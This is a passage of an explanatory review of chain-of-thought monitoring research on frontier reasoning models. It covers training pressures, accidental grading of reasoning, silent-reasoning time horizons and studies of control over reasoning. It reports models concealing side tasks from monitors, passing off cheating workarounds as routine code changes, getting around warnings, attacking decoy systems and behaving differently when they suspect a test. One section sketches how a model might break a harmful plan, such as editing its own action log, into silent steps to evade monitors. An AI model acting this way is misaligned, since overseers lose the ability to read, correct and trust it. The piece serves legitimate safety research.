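Some of the tests are also noisy. If a planted hint raises the share of answers choosing one option from 20 in 100 to 23 in 100, the rise could easily be luck, and then the reasoning contains nothing for a monitor to find. A researcher might keep only the questions where the hint seemed to have a large effect, but scoring the monitor on the same runs used to select them would let in questions where the effect was luck. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, released most of the datasets with a new filter that aims to make the estimates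 more robust to such questions. It uses cross-fitting, which generally means selecting on one part of the data and measuring on another. OpenAI published its results on the two training runs four months before that release, so they are better evidence against a large drop than against a small one.

Another result from the December study suggests why not training the reasoning may matter. The researchers asked models follow-up questions about what they had just done, such as whether they had used a hint in a meaningful way. This helped monitors, especially when the models had originally reasoned only briefly, but it helped less when the monitor could read only the model's reply and not its new reasoning. OpenAI concluded that models reveal less to the user than in their chain of thought. Developers train replies heavily and mostly try not to train reasoning, so critics of training pressure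 would predict this difference. But the difference could also have another cause, because people write differently in a notebook than in a letter, and a model that learned from human text might do the same.

### The monitorability tax

In the same study, longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor, and the effect of model size depended on how long the model reasoned. A larger model does more computation per token, so it can do more reasoning in its activations. But a small model may be too weak to make good use of a chain of thought.

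To separate these effects, OpenAI pretrained a family of models with amounts of compute that differed by up to a factor of 100, then trained each with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks. The researchers ran every model at several levels of reasoning effort and compared the monitorability of equally capable models, measuring capability by the average score on three standard tests. A small model that reasoned for longer could often match a large one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor, but it used more computing power in total.

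Suppose a large model uses 10 units of computation per token and solves a task in 1,000 tokens, for a total of 10,000 units. A small model uses only 2 units per token but needs 8,000 tokens to do equally well, for a total of 16,000 units, which is 6,000 more than the large model.

| Choice | Computation | Performance | Ease of monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, 1,000 tokens | 10,000 | Baseline | Lowest |
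| Small model, 8,000 tokens | 16,000 | Same as baseline | Highest |
| Large model, 1,600 tokens | 16,000 | Slightly above baseline | In between |

A developer who switches from the first choice to the second uses 60% more compute for the same performance. A developer who already planned to use 16,000 units could have had the third, so choosing the second means giving up the large model's slightly better performance. OpenAI calls both the extra compute and the lost performance a "monitorability tax". In its experiments, monitorability improved greatly with only a small loss of capability.

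The measurement leaves out the time a user waits, which could matter a great deal if the small model has to write eight times as much. OpenAI also trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one was well off the trend, possibly by chance. It measured capability on the same kinds of task as in training. If large models handle unfamiliar tasks better, the real tax would be higher.

The December study found little sign that reinforcement learning was making models less monitorable, but some evidence that larger models were less monitorable than smaller ones of the same capability. A developer who makes models larger and shortens their reasoning loses monitorability through both changes, even if training never penalises the content of that reasoning.

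### The November 2026 study

OpenAI returned to the question on 10 November 2026, after reporting a drop in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra. The new study examined changes in training between GPT-5 and Astra, according to the Russian business publication Инк. Its conclusion was more pessimistic than that of the December 2025 study, partly because the researchers measured two proxies, no-CoT capability and chain-of-thought controllability, rather than testing whether monitors caught particular behaviour.

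They found that no-CoT capability improves as a base model's perplexity falls. Perplexity measures how surprised a model is by real text. If $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, then over $N$ tokens

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i\right).$$

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a model that gives each one a probability of one in five has a perplexity of 5. The purpose of pretraining is to lower perplexity. Developers can remove a faulty penalty once somebody notices it, but they are unlikely to give up better pretraining.

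Some architectural changes also improved reasoning without a chain of thought. OpenAI could still be right to deny that recurrent depth had made Astra harder to monitor, since an architectural change that matters in general may explain little about one model. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* suggests changes in the pretraining data as another possible cause, which OpenAI hadn't considered. The data may now contain many descriptions of AI companies reading their models' reasoning, and a model could learn from these that its own reasoning is being read.

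OpenAI's November finding that reinforcement learning can increase controllability is harder to reconcile with earlier work. In March, researchers from OpenAI and several universities had found that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers reduced controllability by more than a factor of ten, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*. The mixture of training tasks may explain the difference. Rewards for solving mathematics problems give a model no reason to obey instructions about how it thinks, whereas rewards for closely following a user's instructions might teach a habit that extends to its reasoning. If so, the effect of reinforcement learning depends on what a company trains its models to do.

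Инк reports that in some of the tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no more successful at getting past monitors. This supports OpenAI's caveat that these proxies are imperfect, so the November study doesn't overturn the December result. A model can become more capable of silent reasoning for some time before a test of its behaviour shows any change. The proxies may therefore give early warning of such a change, or they may turn out to be a false alarm if models keep writing openly about things they could have left out.

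### Reasoning that developers graded by accident

Accidents in training have also provided some evidence. In May 2026 OpenAI disclosed that during part of the training of some recent models, the AI graders that score attempts in reinforcement learning could see the chain of thought. It discovered this when it built a system to detect such errors automatically and ran it on past training. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines how well OpenAI supported its conclusion that the exposure probably did no substantial harm. OpenAI had shared an early draft of its analysis with Redwood and revised it in response to criticism.

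The affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts. OpenAI first checked whether seeing the reasoning had changed the grader's scores, and found no easily measured effect. It then measured monitorability over the affected stages of training, using the score from *Monitoring Monitorability*, and found it fairly constant. OpenAI also repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant, but not for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and again found no effect on the monitorability score.

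These checks make a large effect unlikely, but Redwood Research points out that they could have missed a small one. Two versions of the grader without access to the reasoning, given slightly differently worded instructions, agreed with each other about as often as the grader with access agreed with one without. If the two versions without access disagree on perhaps 3% of attempts, an extra 1% of disagreement caused by the reasoning wouldn't stand out.

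At the scale of frontier training, 1% could be a lot. Redwood guesses that the whole run may have involved ten trillion tokens. If the grader handled 1.5% of them, and seeing the reasoning changed its score in 1% of those cases, the number of tokens affected would be

$$0.01 \times 0.015 \times 10^{13} = 1.5 \text{ billion}.$$

Redwood thinks even this small fraction might involve more reinforcement learning than almost any published study of how quickly such training damages monitorability. OpenAI knows the real figure but treats it as commercially sensitive.

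The accident could also have caused damage that the monitorability score doesn't measure. In a scenario that Redwood Research invented, a model mentions a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader penalizes it only in those attempts. The model stops mentioning the desire, but the rest of its reasoning and its monitorability score stay the same. Such a model would probably still reveal a harmful plan while carrying one out, so monitoring would still work as a means of control. But developers would lose early evidence that the model had dangerous goals, and later models trained on its text might also leave such goals unmentioned. Redwood estimated a roughly 3% chance that the accident had suppressed this sort of admission.

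OpenAI also ran experiments to see how much grading it takes to change a model's reasoning. Various amounts of training didn't change the properties it looked at, such as how confident the reasoning sounds. In all but one experiment, the pressure affected more samples than it had in any of the released models. Redwood Research finds this compelling for those properties but doubts that it is conclusive for rare admissions, which may respond to training at a different speed. OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern that Redwood's reviewer would have felt on learning of the accident. That judgement requires some trust in OpenAI because some of its reassurances rest on unpublished information, and it wouldn't convince a reader who suspected the company of choosing its evidence selectively.

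Anthropic's comparable error affected a larger share of training, exposing the model's reasoning to graders in about 8% of episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. Redwood Research argues that the company should have reworked its process after finding the earlier, smaller error in Claude Opus 4.6, which mostly affected episodes near the end of training. The percentages aren't a good guide to which company did more harm, because the harm also depends on how much the reasoning affected the graders' scores. If it had no effect, the error put no pressure on the reasoning, but a strong effect could do damage in far fewer episodes.

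Redwood Research also warns against focusing too much on accidents like these. Fine-tuning on text from earlier models and spillover from training on outputs could plausibly have affected the same models more than the tiny amount of accidental grading did. Both are routine, and a system that looks for graders with access to the reasoning wouldn't flag either.

### Which pressures have done damage

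The results line up fairly well once they are arranged by the type of pressure and the scale at which researchers tested it.

| Pressure | Scale of the evidence | Effect on monitorability |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty when a monitor catches bad reasoning | Experiments, including Baker's on an OpenAI model | Clear damage when the penalty conflicts with the task reward |
| Penalty on particular words | Skaf's experiments | Models replace the words and keep the method |
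| Penalty on outputs only | Drori's experiments | Damage through spillover, which two remedies reduce |
| Penalty on length | MacDermott's and Kaufmann's experiments | No consistent effect; damage where the task leaves nothing to cut |
| Reward for correct answers | Two frontier runs and smaller experiments | Early gains, then little change at the frontier; hidden hacking in two sets of mathematical tasks |
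| Accidental grading | Released models from OpenAI and Anthropic | No measurable change at OpenAI; unknown at Anthropic |
| More pretraining | A family of OpenAI models, plus the proxies in the November study | Less monitorable at equal capability; more able to reason silently |

Experiments that deliberately applied strong pressure show the clearest damage, while the most reassuring results come from frontier runs with weak or no pressure. Nobody has published a test of strong, conflicting pressure over a full frontier training run, and a responsible developer wouldn't want to release the resulting model. The effect of moderate pressure at large scale, which matters most for routine output training, is therefore uncertain. On present evidence, rewarding correct answers is much safer for monitorability than rewarding innocent-looking reasoning. But the hardest pressure to avoid comes from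 better pretraining, which lets models solve harder problems before they write anything down, even when no reward is faulty.

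## How much can models do without writing it down?

*When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons et al., 2025) found that models had trouble hiding their reasoning when a task was hard enough that they had to write it out. The models tested were those available in 2025, all older than GPT-6 Astra. The finding also applies only to tasks that a model can't do without writing out its reasoning. There are fewer of those each time models get better at working without a chain of thought, an improvement that researchers have started to measure in minutes.

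### Minutes of human work

Researchers collect problems, estimate how long each would take a skilled person, and make a model answer immediately, checking that it wrote no reasoning first. Models tend to do well on problems that take a person ten seconds and badly on problems that take an hour. Researchers fit a curve to the results to find the human solving time at which the model succeeds half the time, which they call its 50% time horizon. They also correct for lucky guesses, since a model that chooses randomly among four options is right a quarter of the time.

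A no-CoT horizon of three minutes means that the model has an even chance of solving a problem that would take a person three minutes. The model itself answers almost at once.

Gould and colleagues built a large set of such tests for *Think Fast* (2026). The tests range from school mathematics and sudoku to spotting sabotage in another model's work, and most allow only a one-token answer, so the model gets a single pass through its layers. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about three minutes. Using data from 2019 to April 2026, the team predicted that horizons could pass seven minutes by 2028 and estimated 30 minutes by the end of the decade, as they recall in a follow-up post, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*. Going from three minutes to 30 takes a little over three doublings, so the forecast implies that horizons double every year or slightly longer.

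### How far Astra jumped

The team ran the tests on Astra in September 2026. In the follow-up post, they estimate that its 50% horizon is between eight minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. If that is right, Astra had already reached about the level they had expected of models at the end of the decade.

The range is wide because Astra is nearly too good for the tests. It scored at least 98% on ten of the 37, while GPT-5.5 did so on four, and a test that a model always passes can't show where the model would start to fail. When the team fitted the curve to the 31 one-token tests alone, they got a horizon of two and a half hours, which they didn't believe. They added ten imaginary tests with problems of between two and 96 hours, assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them, and got about 19 minutes. With only three imaginary tests, of four, eight and 16 hours, the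 estimate was 43 minutes. When they instead removed the tests that Astra had saturated, the estimate was nine minutes.

One commenter asked what justified the zeros. The team answered that Astra already does badly on some fairly short puzzles, so it would be surprising if it could solve problems that take a person days without writing out its reasoning. That seems reasonable, but the headline number still depends partly on an assumption about tests nobody has run.

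The curve itself is also informative. With the imaginary tests included, its slope and midpoint give a success rate for a problem of *t* minutes of roughly

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/18.7)^{0.55}}.$$

| Time a person needs | Success rate on the fitted curve |
|---|---|
| 1.5 minutes | 80% |
| 5 minutes | 67% |
| 18.7 minutes | 50% |
| 1 hour | 34% |
| 8 hours | 14% |

Astra's success rate falls very gradually as problems get longer. The problems it solves 80% of the time are about twelve times shorter than those it solves half the time. The curve isn't believable for the longest problems, since it gives Astra a one-in-seven chance on eight-hour problems even though the team assumed a score of zero at that length. The curve is flat mostly because Astra's results differ so much between kinds of test. Its horizon was about 24 minutes for competition mathematics, a minute and a half for sudoku,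 and 15 seconds for KenKen, a number puzzle that combines sudoku with arithmetic.

On the same questions, Astra scored at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 tests, with an average gain of 19.5 percentage points. These scores are a better guide than a comparison suggested in a note in the post, which sets GPT-5.5's three-minute horizon against the median of the 16 tests that each gave Astra a usable horizon. That median is two to three minutes, which would imply no change, but it leaves out the tests that Astra saturated, including some of those on which it had improved most, while GPT-5.5's figure pools all the tests. The team gave Astra a different instruction from the one used for earlier models because it helped bring out silent answers. They don't think this harms the comparison, but running GPT-5.5 again with the new instruction would settle the question.

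The UK's AI Security Institute found a jump of similar size in a study of mathematics alone, published on 2 December 2026. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition-maths student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The best model the institute had tested before managed about six minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* cites a lower estimate for Astra from the institute, 30 minutes, also on mathematics. The two figures may come from different stages of the work or different sets of problems. *Think Fast* estimates 24 minutes, with a range of 17 to 41. Together, these estimates make it fairly safe to say that Astra's horizon on competition mathematics is in the tens of minutes.

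The institute's researchers write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". The abstract doesn't list silent reasoning among the faster changes, though a sevenfold jump suggests it could be one.

Astra also did much better than its competitors in an independent test quoted by Understanding AI. Its odds of doing a reasoning task without a chain of thought were 8.6 times those of the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which was released in the same month. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so this doesn't mean Astra solves 8.6 times as many problems. If Fable solved half of them, Astra would solve about 90%. If Fable solved 10%, Astra would solve about 49%.

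### Better pretraining or looped layers

On the old trend, a horizon of three minutes in April 2026 would have grown to about four minutes by September. Astra's was probably between 15 and 40 minutes, roughly four to ten times as long, so either its pretraining was unusually good, or repeating some of its layers gave it more steps per token, or both.

Looping should help most on problems where each step depends on the one before, while better pretraining should help more widely, including on questions that mainly need knowledge. *Think Fast* ran the same tests on both OpenAI models, which gives some idea of where the gains appear.

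| Test, without written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Inferring a rule from coloured grids (ARC-AGI-2) | 1% | 55% |
| Causal reasoning | 44% | 100% |
| Following a chain of lookups | 63% | 100% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 64% | 89% |
| A-level exam questions with written answers | 69% | 78% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |

The team reads this as much better performance on tasks that require serial reasoning, and the lookup test is a good example. Each lookup tells the model where to look next, so it can't do them all at once, yet Astra made no mistakes on chains of up to ten. That fits the looping explanation. Sudoku doesn't fit it so well, because sudoku also involves long chains of deduction and Astra barely improved, though the chains may simply be too long for either model. And the gain of 25 points on science questions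 suggests that Astra is also a better model in the ordinary sense. (The A-level score had less room to rise.)

The size of the jump doesn't settle the question either. The earlier LessWrong estimate was that doubling a model's layers makes the tasks it can do silently about six times longer. That would raise a three-minute horizon to 18 minutes, close to the figure for Astra in *Think Fast*. But the match is probably a coincidence, or at least weak evidence, because Pachocki's factor of two compares Astra with GPT-4, not with GPT-5.5, whose depth outsiders don't know.

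Comparing Astra with Fable has a similar weakness. If Fable had the same general ability and no looping, the gap between them would be decent evidence that looping matters. But it isn't publicly known whether Fable repeats any layers, and the two models come from different companies with different training data.

Testing whether better pretraining and looping reinforce each other would take at least four models. A developer could pretrain two base models, one with much lower perplexity than the other, and make a looped and an unlooped version of each, keeping the data and the number of distinct layers the same. Suppose the weaker base model had a no-CoT horizon of three minutes without looping and nine with it, and the stronger one had a horizon of six minutes without looping. If the two effects were independent, better pretraining would double the horizon and looping would triple it, so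 the stronger looped model should reach 18 minutes. A result of 40 minutes would mean that better pretraining makes looping more effective, and the combination would then be the main concern. The developer should also compare the models when they are allowed to write out their reasoning, because a change that improves written and unwritten reasoning equally is just general progress.

OpenAI could run a cheaper test by giving Astra fewer passes and measuring how far its horizon falls. But unless OpenAI varied the number of passes during training, as Huginn's developers did, Astra might fail simply because it wasn't trained to run with fewer, and the fall would exaggerate how much looping contributes.

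Until someone publishes such a comparison, the best guess is that both explanations are partly right. OpenAI's November study found that better base models and some architectural changes each improve silent reasoning, and the pattern of Astra's scores looks like a mixture of the two effects.

### Plans that take minutes and plans that take hours

A person could think of some harmful plans in five minutes. For example, an agent might notice that it can edit a record of its own actions, decide that doing so would help it, and pick a moment when the change would look routine. On the fitted curve, Astra solves about two-thirds of five-minute problems without writing anything. If plans were like test problems, a monitor that found no such plan in Astra's chain of thought could conclude very little about whether Astra had one. The need to write such plans down gave some protection when horizons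 were three minutes, but it now gives hardly any.

A commenter on *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* argued that even four minutes is enough for a person to ask whether they want to escape and which harmless-looking actions would let them investigate how. On a long task, an agent could think like this any number of times. Another commenter replied that 15 to 60 minutes isn't enough for real long-term planning or for getting past good monitors, provided that AI companies are moderately competent, but doubted that they are.

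They could both be right, because many short stretches of silent reasoning don't automatically add up to a long one. Suppose a plan takes a person four hours to work out. A model with a horizon of 20 minutes would have to split it into at least 12 stretches and carry its conclusions from one to the next. Those conclusions have to go through text to reach the model's lower layers again, so part of the plan should appear in text a monitor can read at 11 or more points. With a horizon of three minutes, there would be at least 79.

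Reliability makes a long silent plan harder still. If each 20-minute stretch succeeds half the time, the chance that all 12 succeed is

$$0.5^{12} = \frac{1}{4{,}096}.$$

The model could work in shorter stretches, on which it is more reliable. Astra succeeds about 80% of the time on stretches of a minute and a half, but the plan would take 160 of them, with 159 handovers. The model would still get about 32 wrong, and finding and fixing those errors would probably take more writing. Real plans don't divide this neatly, and mistakes in different parts are not independent. But the arithmetic shows why a model that can do 20 minutes of work silently is still far from being able to do an afternoon's planning silently.

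The institute's more hopeful findings rest on the same reasoning. 凤凰网科技 reports that the institute still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to conceal or needs long reasoning. Understanding AI likewise notes that Astra can often answer relatively easy problems directly but still needs a chain of thought for harder ones, though a shorter one than earlier models wrote.

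How long this protection lasts depends on the trend. If horizons double every year, a model with a horizon of 20 minutes in September 2026 would be followed by one with a horizon of four hours in

$$\log_2(240/20) \approx 3.6 \text{ years},$$

or around the spring of 2030. Starting from the ends of the range for Astra, an hour and eight minutes, the wait would be two years or nearly five. But Astra itself didn't follow the yearly doubling. One more jump of the same size would take the horizon from 20 minutes to more than two hours in a single release. According to 凤凰网科技, the institute's researchers see no sign that the decline in monitorability will reverse by itself.

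A change in architecture could also make this calculation obsolete. Experts disagree about whether latent-reasoning architectures will become dominant, according to Taylor and colleagues' post on the institute's earlier report. A model that passed its internal state forward instead of text wouldn't need the 11 handovers. It might still reason badly, as the small models built this way often do, but text would no longer be what limited it.

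### From maths problems to plans

All of this treats a plan like a long test question, which is a weak comparison. A maths problem comes with everything needed to solve it and has one fixed answer. An agent has to find out what it can do, act, look at the result and revise. Four hours of planning may therefore consist of many short decisions separated by new information. That could make a harmful project easier than a four-hour proof for a model to carry out without writing down its reasoning, because the result of each action arrives as text and leaves the model less to remember.

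The time a person needs for a problem is also a poor measure of how much thinking a model does. A student may spend most of 40 minutes on algebra, or on trying methods that don't work, while a model that has seen thousands of similar problems recognises the right method straight away. No model has had comparable practice at secretly undermining a particular company's systems, so its horizon there might be far shorter. A horizon measured on one kind of problem also carries over badly to others. Astra's horizon on competition mathematics was about 100 times its horizon on KenKen, and it isn't obvious which of the two is more like planning.

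The *Think Fast* suite includes some tests closer to the subject. Without written reasoning, GPT-5.5 scored 36% on a set of open-ended questions about strategic scheming, and Astra scored 85%. On a numerical version, also without written reasoning, they scored 68% and 92%. These are among the more worrying results in the post, but each set has only about 100 questions, and the range for Astra's horizon on the open-ended set is too wide to be useful. Answering a question about a scheme is also much easier than carrying one out over several days while doing real work for someone.

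The tests may understate what models can do, because they mostly measure what a model can work out before a one-token answer. An agent produces thousands of tokens of ordinary text and can compute other things while it does so. *Think Fast* tested this by adding meaningless filler to the questions, and 500 tokens of it raised Astra's score on competition mathematics from 77% to about 89%. Lanham and colleagues had found no such benefit when they gave a 2023 model rows of dots, so this ability may be fairly new. Filler lets a model do more calculations in parallel, but it doesn't lengthen the longest chain of dependent steps. It made no clear difference on several other tests, and a small amount made Astra do worse on the numerical scheming questions.

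The tests also measure only what Astra can do when the researchers tell it not to reason in writing. Without that instruction, it may well write down plans that it could have kept in its activations.

A closer test would give the model agent tasks of known length, let it act but not reason in text, and find the length at which its plans fail. The results would need careful interpretation, because an agent can also use notes in file names, code comments and messages as working memory. A monitor would have access to these notes only if it read the agent's actions as well as its chain of thought.

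## Can models choose what their reasoning reveals?

When a task is too easy to require written reasoning, a monitor depends on the model's propensity, its tendency to write about what it is doing even when it doesn't need to. This offers little protection if the model can leave something out whenever it has a reason to, so researchers have begun to test how well models can control what their reasoning contains.

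### The CoT-Control test

In March 2026, Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues, from OpenAI and several universities, introduced a test called CoT-Control. Each task is an ordinary benchmark problem with one added instruction about the reasoning. For example, a model might have to answer a genetics question without writing "chromosome" in its chain of thought. Other instructions ask it to use only lowercase letters or to add a given word to each sentence. The test has more than 13,000 tasks, and a model's score is the share of its chains of thought that follow the instruction.

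The researchers would prefer to test whether a model with bad goals could hide them from a monitor. Such a model is hard to find, so as a proxy they test whether models follow harmless instructions, such as one about using the word "chromosome".

OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reports that the 13 models tested obeyed between 0.1% and 15.4% of instructions about their reasoning. The models usually understood the instructions. Many wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking an instruction, then kept breaking it. They were much better at following instructions about their answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 obeyed 61.9% of those but only 2.7% of the instructions about its reasoning, according to *abhayesian's Shortform*, a LessWrong post that cites the paper.

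Larger models had somewhat more control over their reasoning, though the effect tapered off at larger sizes. Longer reasoning reduced control, perhaps simply because a longer text gives a model more chances to make a mistake. A model that follows an instruction in 99% of its sentences would write ten sentences without a mistake about 90% of the time, but 100 sentences only about 37% of the time. Control also fell during reinforcement learning, though this was found in one small open model, OLMo-3-7B, trained on mathematics.

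OpenAI called low control "a feature, not a bug". A monitor has more reason to trust reasoning that the model can't reshape. Telling the models that someone was monitoring them raised their control scores only slightly. Control also seemed to fall with more reinforcement learning and longer thinking, and developers were increasing both. But the company admitted that nobody knew why control was so low or whether it would stay low. It promised to publish the scores in its system cards, starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking, as an early warning if control rises.

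### Signs that low control was fragile

In an April research note for METR, Nishimura-Gasparian (2026) reported training four open models on 240 examples of reasoning that followed instructions. Their average score on CoT-Control rose from 2.9% to 8.8%, although most of its instructions differed from those in the training examples. That is still low, but so little training is unlikely to have taught the models a new skill, and Nishimura-Gasparian thinks it brought out an ability they already had. The note also lists scores for three successive OpenAI models, which rose from 2.6% for GPT-5 to 6.0% for GPT-5.1 and 15.4% for GPT-5.2, the top of the range in March. OpenAI seemed unsure what had caused the rise.

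*The First Few Tokens Matter* (Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis, 2026) partly explains the low scores. Two of the open models studied began almost every chain of thought with "Okay", whatever the instruction. When an instruction applied to every word or sentence, such as writing in capitals, nearly all the failures began with the first word. The instruction made suitable first words more likely, but their combined probability stayed below 0.25%. So the models often failed because of how they habitually start, not because they couldn't reason in the required form, and training can change such a habit unintentionally.

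### From 1.7% to 60.9%

Six months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported much greater control in newer models. Because long reasoning is harder to control, the card compares chains of thought of similar length. Among those of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the instruction 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra 60.9%. (These scores can't be compared directly with the March range, which covers reasoning of all lengths, so they don't show that GPT-5.5 had less control than GPT-5.2.) The UK's AI Security Institute also found a large increase in its own tests, from 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 93% for Astra, though Astra's control weakened considerably over longer stretches of reasoning.

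In one of OpenAI's examples, models were asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told to think about anything else. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol discussed the question anyway. Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug near a window, then answered correctly.

That example is limited evidence of control, because a model can recall a name without working anything out. It tests both control of the reasoning and the ability to answer without reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's gains in the two went together. Better evidence comes from a physics problem in which the models were told to alternate capital and small letters throughout their reasoning. GPT-5.5 spent much of its reasoning on how, or whether, to follow the instruction, and then didn't follow it. Astra did the whole calculation in alternating capital and small letters and got the right answer.

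An average score can also hide differences between kinds of control. Van Deventer and colleagues compared twelve models and found that those good at adding text or changing its style were, if anything, slightly worse at leaving things out. Models that were good at leaving things out were often harder to monitor, while those good at adding or restyling text were mostly easier to monitor. The average could therefore rise without any loss of monitorability. This is a good reason to report the kinds separately, but it doesn't account for Astra's result, because Astra improved on all eight types of instruction that OpenAI reported. The smaller GPT-6 Sol, released later in September, scored 23.2% and improved on only some of them.

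OLMo's control over its reasoning had fallen during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI's November study confirmed that Astra's rose. OpenAI is fairly confident that the rise wasn't caused by any significant direct grading of the reasoning, and quite confident that it wasn't caused by changes in architecture. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* predicts that monitoring the chain of thought will probably never be easier than it is now, and that within a year it will very likely be unable to do the job OpenAI relies on it for. The jump between two models makes that forecast plausible, but two models are weak evidence of a trend.

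### Less revealing reasoning and better behaviour

OpenAI also measured Astra's monitorability directly, using the tests from *Monitoring Monitorability* with GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor. When the monitor read only the chain of thought, it did worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths of reasoning. Most of the gap came from Astra's shorter reasoning, which was more often empty or nearly empty. On several tests, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer chains of equal length.

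The gap remained on two tests. In one, a patient's opinion influenced Astra's answers to health questions, but Astra's reasoning gave a rationale that looked unrelated to that opinion. On impossible coding tasks, Astra tended to describe a cheating workaround as ordinary reorganisation of the code, while GPT-5.6 Sol more often wrote that it was bypassing the constraint. OpenAI says this is consistent with an increase in motivated reasoning, but doesn't treat it as proof of deliberate hiding.

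A monitor given only actions and final answers did better on Astra than on its predecessor, partly because Astra's answers more often mentioned what had influenced them. But a monitor given everything, as OpenAI's is in practice, still did worse on Astra at most lengths, so the clearer answers didn't make up for the less informative reasoning.

The same card reports that Astra behaves better than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models and had both models redo the last step of each in a simulation. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, 53% fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol's 73. Serious misbehaviour means actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

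Astra's less informative reasoning could explain some of the improvement, though, because OpenAI judged misbehaviour from the chain of thought. Suppose both models misbehaved in 73 tasks and the monitor caught every case by GPT-5.6 Sol. It would have to miss 39 of Astra's cases, or 53%, to produce the same result. That is a large share, but missing fewer cases could still account for part of the improvement.

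Tests of the models' actions give better evidence. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around a warning in 64% of attempts, compared with 19% for Astra. When OpenAI placed vulnerable decoy systems near very hard security tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked them 55.4% of the time and Astra never did. Shorter reasoning cannot explain differences this large.

Astra may have behaved well partly because it suspected a test. In the simulation of coding work, it wrote that it might be in a test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI excluded tasks where either model had voiced this suspicion, it still found about 57% fewer serious flags for Astra than for Sol. But this check misses suspicions that a model doesn't write down, and Astra writes down less. Apollo Research, which tested Astra for three days, found even more of these remarks in its own scenarios. It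 concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour there were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

### Whether control leads to concealment

Astra has more control over its reasoning than its predecessor and is less monitorable, but it is also better at silent reasoning, so comparing the two models can't isolate the effect of control. Yong, Arnav and colleagues tried to increase control separately in *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (November 2026). They trained a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, on mathematical reasoning that another model had rewritten in various harmless styles. None of the examples showed a model hiding anything or mentioned a monitor. The trained model became better at following many other kinds of instructions about its reasoning, including instructions to avoid particular words.

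The researchers then gave it side tasks to complete along with its main task, and a monitor looked for signs of the side task in its reasoning. On the score that multiplies the true-positive and true-negative rates, monitorability fell from 0.94 for the original model to 0.68 for the trained one, without any request to hide. With such a request, it fell to 0.22. The researchers had set the monitor to raise false alarms on about 5% of clean runs. If that rate held, the monitor's catch rate would be

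$$0.94 / 0.95 \approx 99\%$$

for the original model and

$$0.68 / 0.95 \approx 72\%$$

for the trained one. The monitor would go from missing about one side task in 100 to missing 28.

The trained model completed about as many side tasks as the original when nobody asked it to hide them, so it hadn't just stopped doing them. It wrote less, but it was also harder to monitor when the researchers compared reasoning of similar length. In the transcripts they inspected, the usual failure was that the model did the side task and never mentioned it.

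Demanding tasks stayed more visible. Training lowered the monitorability score by an average of 0.16 on physics side tasks that the model could sometimes solve without writing, and by 0.07 on those that required written reasoning. Yong and colleagues found a similar pattern when they gave a much larger model, Kimi K2.6, the same kind of training and let it act as an agent. It could omit a hidden objective from its reasoning in a short run, but over longer runs its monitorability approached a perfect score unless the instructions told it to hide the objective.

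Instructing the small model to be explicit about side tasks or outside influences recovered much of the loss in monitorability. Monitorability returned to about its original level on one set of questions, rose above it on another, and fell slightly on a third. Because a model can control what its reasoning leaves out, developers could instruct it to include more.

It's not clear that asking a frontier model to make its reasoning more monitorable would work. In one coding test, OpenAI asked Astra to make its reasoning either more or less monitorable. Astra could make it less monitorable but apparently not more. Yong and colleagues also warn that their result doesn't establish a reliable defence against a model that is trying to deceive its monitor. Such a model might ignore the request.

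Their experiment is the best evidence so far that harmless training can reduce disclosure, but it doesn't prove that greater control was the cause. Each training example contained one problem and reasoning about only that problem. The model may have learned to write only about its main task, and its greater control may have been a separate effect of the same training. The researchers don't claim to know the mechanism, and they haven't tested whether reinforcement learning, which developers use for much of the later training, would have the same effect.

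Other studies give mixed evidence on whether models with more control over their reasoning are more likely to conceal it. According to Van Deventer and colleagues, Reilly Haskins and colleagues trained models on documents about monitoring and found that those with more control beforehand were more likely to obscure their reasoning afterwards. This held for several kinds of instruction but not for changes of letter case. In some of OpenAI's November tests, however, more control didn't help models get past monitors. The most reasonable reading is that control makes concealment easier but isn't enough to cause it.

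### Ability and inclination

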